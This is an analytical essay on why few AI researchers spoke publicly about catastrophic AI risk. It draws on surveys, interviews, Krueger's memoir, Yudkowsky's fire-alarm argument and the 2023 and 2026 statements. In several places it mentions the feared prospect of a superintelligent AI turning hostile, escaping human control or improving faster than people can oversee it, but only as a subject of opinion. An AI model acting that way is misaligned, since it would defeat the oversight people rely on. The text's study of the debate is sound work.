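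Showing people one picture is a weak test of the influence of films they may have watched several times since childhood. If The Terminator had already shaped their views, one more image would add nothing. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring habits by interviewing members of the same panel again later in 2020. Following technology news predicted how their support for AI changed, while watching science fiction did so only in combination with other habits, such as following the news. In that period, 55% of news coverage presented AI as social progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control.

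Brewer and colleagues also point out that nobody had systematically counted how often AI is menacing on screen. Film and television have produced plenty of likeable machines, such as Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films, so people who watch a lot of science fiction do not necessarily see mostly dangerous ones.

The strongest evidence that stories influenced attitudes concerns autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that Americans were just as willing to support a campaign against them when a survey described the weapons neutrally as when it used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She concluded that activists were drawing on an existing fear. In a further experiment on science fiction and autonomous weapons, which they introduced on the politics site Good Authority, she and Kevin Young found that people who watched more science fiction had more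 reservations about robotics. The films may have caused those reservations, or people uneasy about robots may enjoy films in which the robots are evil.

The evidence does not support the claim that films created the public's fear of AI. Fiction more plausibly affected how people pictured AI. Cave and colleagues suggest that someone who imagines AI as a robot may worry about armed machines and overlook a biased program that sorts job applications.

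### Whether it made the danger easy to dismiss

Some people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously think the Terminator films discredited the danger, because people who hear "AI might destroy humanity" remember robots that hate people and a hero who travels through time, and decide the idea is silly. Critics of the 2014 warnings did often argue against the films' version of the risk instead of Bostrom's.

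The British public did not find the idea silly, though. Almost twice as many people thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than humans as thought it unlikely. The American experiment is also evidence against the complaint. If film villains made the danger look ridiculous, they should have weakened the message about the end of humanity, but support for AI was lowest where the two appeared together. This evidence is indirect, because Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for AI, not whether the danger was real.

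The complaint is more convincing about experts and officials, who have a reputation to protect. A scientist who tells a journalist that computers may take over risks being quoted beside a picture of the Terminator, while a member of the public can tell a pollster the same thing without risk. Neither the British survey nor the American experiments looked at scientists separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

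## Why few researchers spoke about the risk

David Krueger already feared that AI might drive humanity extinct when he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few groups then working on deep learning. In a memoir published online in 2026, he recalls expecting the experts either to have good reasons not to worry or to look forward to machines replacing people. Most of them had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said it would eat the earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

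Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made AI risk hard for the group to ignore in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the alarm on people reading too much science fiction, and argued that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. An argument on the group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says that at first nearly everyone he talked to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering, but that from about 2016 people were polite. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

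In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and found a similar lack of interest. Gates remarks in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most had not thought much about the world more than fifty years ahead. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would like to work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

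Krueger's memoir is good evidence that a leading group treated AI risk as an odd subject. However, he has campaigned on it for a decade and may remember the rebuffs better than the friendly conversations. He also cannot report what people who kept quiet were thinking. Gates's sample is much broader, but people often don't know why they never took up a subject, and an interviewee who has just heard an argument for the first time may invent a reason on the spot. Both sources help identify possible reasons for the silence, but they are weaker evidence of how much each reason mattered.

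### Cranks, winters, careers and distance

People who did speak about the risk most often cite embarrassment as the reason others didn't. Krueger says that talk of an AI takeover was even more of a fringe interest than deep learning. His colleagues dismissed Bostrom as a philosopher and Stuart Russell as a relic of AI from before machine learning. Nobody has counted the researchers who had something to say but kept quiet for fear of ridicule.

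Fear of another AI winter is easier to document. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Although the field was booming, 30% expected its funding and jobs to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty. A researcher with that worry has a reason not to announce that superhuman machines are coming soon, but a weaker reason to avoid asking what such machines would do if they came later.

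Careers and funding may have mattered too. Deep learning had been unfashionable for years, and Krueger thinks its pioneers did not want to spoil their success by asking whether it was dangerous. In 2023 Bengio told TIME how hard it was to realise that work he had thought would benefit humanity might be catastrophic. Such motives are difficult to prove because people can have them without noticing. Funding also gave researchers a reason to discuss the risk after Musk began to fund safety research in 2015.

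Many of Gates's interviewees thought the problem was somebody else's to solve. They had other skills and priorities, or assumed that companies and governments were already dealing with it or soon would be. Scientists normally divide up work this way, and a specialist in image recognition need not also study how to control superintelligence. But somebody has to study it, and by MIRI's count only a handful of people were doing so in 2014.

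The best-supported explanation is that researchers sincerely thought the danger was remote. They gave distant dates for advanced AI even in anonymous surveys, where their answers couldn't affect their reputations. Among the interviewees who expected advanced AI eventually, 32% thought it would take up to 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years and 18% thought longer, with some giving more than one answer. Of all interviewees, 22% thought it would never happen.

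Several of these causes applied to Bengio, by his own account. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asks how rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly about the risk. In a passage quoted in a forum post about the essay, he writes that he had ignored the harmful uses of his work because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was "only academic", and that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control. So he thought the danger was remote, but he had not examined that belief closely.

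### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought researchers were holding one another back. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If group members had reacted independently at the same rate as students who were alone, all three would have stayed passive in less than 2% of groups (0.25³). A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

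This is the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present. Yudkowsky attributes it to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm, and sees only others who look calm because they are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this because everyone knows that everyone else can hear it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks it works even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of a fire.

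Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would act as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), making it socially acceptable to react, because every sign of progress would be open to dispute. Even experts might not see AGI coming shortly before it arrived. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were judging how far away AGI was by how hard their work felt with current tools, and that it would feel hard until shortly before AGI arrived.

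Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists hesitantly gave examples, one of which was a robot putting away dishes without breaking them. Yudkowsky concluded that the confident talk of decades was for effect. But a careful scientist might hesitate over any precise public prediction, and Yudkowsky did not know what the two who had stayed quiet believed.

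Grace (2021), who led the surveys of machine learning researchers, tentatively accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disputed the claim about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Britain caught fire in 1979, ten people died in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks embarrassment slows groups down but does not stop them from acting. In her view, groups usually escape danger because evidence builds up and a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

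Pluralistic ignorance can explain the silence about AI only if many researchers were privately worried, thought that few of their colleagues were, and kept quiet for that reason.

The surveys only partly support the idea that researchers were privately worried. In 2016 most machine learning researchers thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, but only about 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. Many therefore had a suspicion that they seldom voiced, but few secretly wanted to act on it and were waiting for permission.

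Michael and colleagues tested whether researchers misjudged one another by asking respondents to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and their predictions were split in much the same way, so researchers knew that opinion was divided. The method could detect false beliefs about colleagues, since it found several on other statements. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, while respondents had predicted 47%. Most research in the field was of dubious scientific value according to 67%, about 19 points more than respondents had predicted.

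This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AGI in mid-2022, but not necessarily in 2014, when Krueger's colleagues were laughing at him. By 2022 language models had made AGI an ordinary topic of argument. The respondents were only about 5% of active NLP researchers, and 37% of them had heard of the survey through Twitter, where they would have seen these arguments. Someone can also want the field to study AGI without fearing it.

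No survey has asked researchers whether they kept quiet because of what they thought their colleagues believed. Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation of their experiment, that people see others are relaxed and sincerely conclude there is no danger. This fits the AI researchers better because it does not require them to hide anything. It is also hard to test, because researchers would report the same low level of concern in a survey whether they had been reassured by their colleagues' calm or had studied the question themselves.

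### Whether arguments changed minds

If researchers simply hadn't encountered the arguments, showing people the arguments should have helped. Scott Alexander tried this in 2016 on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). He assigned each participant one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays argued for taking AI risk seriously, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Participants then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. About half had also answered the questions before reading.

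Average concern rose by half a point. The four essays on AI risk did not differ significantly from one another, but together they did significantly better than the placebo. Most of the specific beliefs moved slightly as well:

| Rated from 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will arrive before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
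| It will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

In October Alexander invited the same people back with *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. However, 1,280 of the 3,627 participants (35%) did not return, and those who did may have been more interested.

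The participants had chosen to read a blog whose author took AI risk seriously, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. Some may have raised their ratings out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander tried to limit this by not asking half of them for an earlier rating, and that half's ratings were much the same. Among the 38% who knew only a little about the subject, ratings moved by 0.8 points, not clearly more than among the rest, so the results do not suggest that newcomers are especially easy to persuade.

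Conversations may persuade researchers more than essays do. Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs five or six months later, though only 15% said they had done anything new at work as a result. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group. Still, both studies suggest that hearing the case for AI risk could make people somewhat more worried without making many of them act.

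### Causes on which researchers did act

AI researchers did speak publicly about weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Yann LeCun, who was publicly dismissing fears of superintelligence. The letter warned of an arms race within years, not decades. Concern for AI's reputation was another reason to speak, as the letter also warned that a public backlash could keep the field from delivering its benefits.

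Three years later, Google employees petitioned successfully against Project Maven, the company's contract to analyse images for the US military. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of machine learning researchers supported Google's decision not to renew the contract, and 9% opposed it. A quarter said they would speak out publicly if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 6% strongly opposed colleagues helping with military logistics, so the researchers were not against all military work.

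Fear for their careers cannot fully explain why so few researchers warned about losing control of AI, because the Google petitioners criticised their own employer. But the petitioners were opposing an existing project that a few executives could end, and they knew exactly what to ask for. Someone worried about superintelligence in 2018 had no similar contract to ask a company to cancel. The petitioners could also oppose one use of AI and carry on with their research, whereas a warning about superintelligence cast doubt on the goal of the whole field.

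Researchers also began to regulate what they published. In 2019, 59% supported reviewing work for possible harm before publishing it. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to submit statements about their papers' impact and rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

### Present harms against future ones

As talking about AI's harms became respectable, a dispute grew over which harms deserved attention. Those who stressed present harms pointed out that AI systems were already treating people unfairly in hiring, policing and the courts. Researchers could identify the victims and measure the damage, and companies could be made to fix it. These critics argued that speculation about superintelligence drew money and attention away from these victims and flattered the companies by making their products seem more powerful than they were. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru later objected that some of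 those warning about runaway AI had invested billions of dollars in the companies building it.

Those who stressed future harms replied that extinction would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the first mistake. Krueger rejected the idea that the worry is a corporate scam, because people were working on the risk before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind existed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued that societies can deal with bias, misinformation and extinction at the same time.

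A biased court program deserved attention even if AI might one day cause a catastrophe, but the program's existence was not evidence that the catastrophe would not happen. The two causes could compete for limited money and researchers' time, but a person could believe in both. Among the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The share was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have been more pessimistic because existing technology had already harmed them disproportionately.

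The dispute over whether to focus on AI's present harms or the risk of extinction probably made it easier for researchers to stay silent about catastrophe. Those who worried about AI's harms could work on fairness or privacy, earn their colleagues' respect, and regard extinction as a distraction.

### The statements of 2023 and 2026

On 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Krueger had proposed the one-sentence format. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, said that speaking up about the most severe risks was still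 difficult and that the statement was meant to make it easier.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from staff at AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories fear that once AI automates AI research, systems may improve faster than people can understand or control them, much as I. J. Good warned in 1965. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

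The signatories were not defying their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. The signatories requested the means to slow down, not a slowdown. They also wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone while its rivals continue, which is a reason for inaction unrelated to embarrassment.

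John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does the same thing. But no single event led to the letter. Concern spread from a few outsiders to professors and then to company staff over more than a decade, which is closer to Grace's description.

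Some of the signatories of 2023 and 2026 did not warn about AI risk earlier because they were not yet worried about it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both dismissed or played down the danger in the mid-2010s, and both say that they later changed their minds.

In the wider profession, the typical machine learning researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in 2016, in 2022 and again in late 2023, so a rise in that estimate can't explain why more people spoke. But the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys, and worried researchers could expect more of their colleagues to share their concern. A student who raised the subject in Montreal in 2013 could name hardly anyone else who was worried, while a student there ten years later could name their own supervisor.
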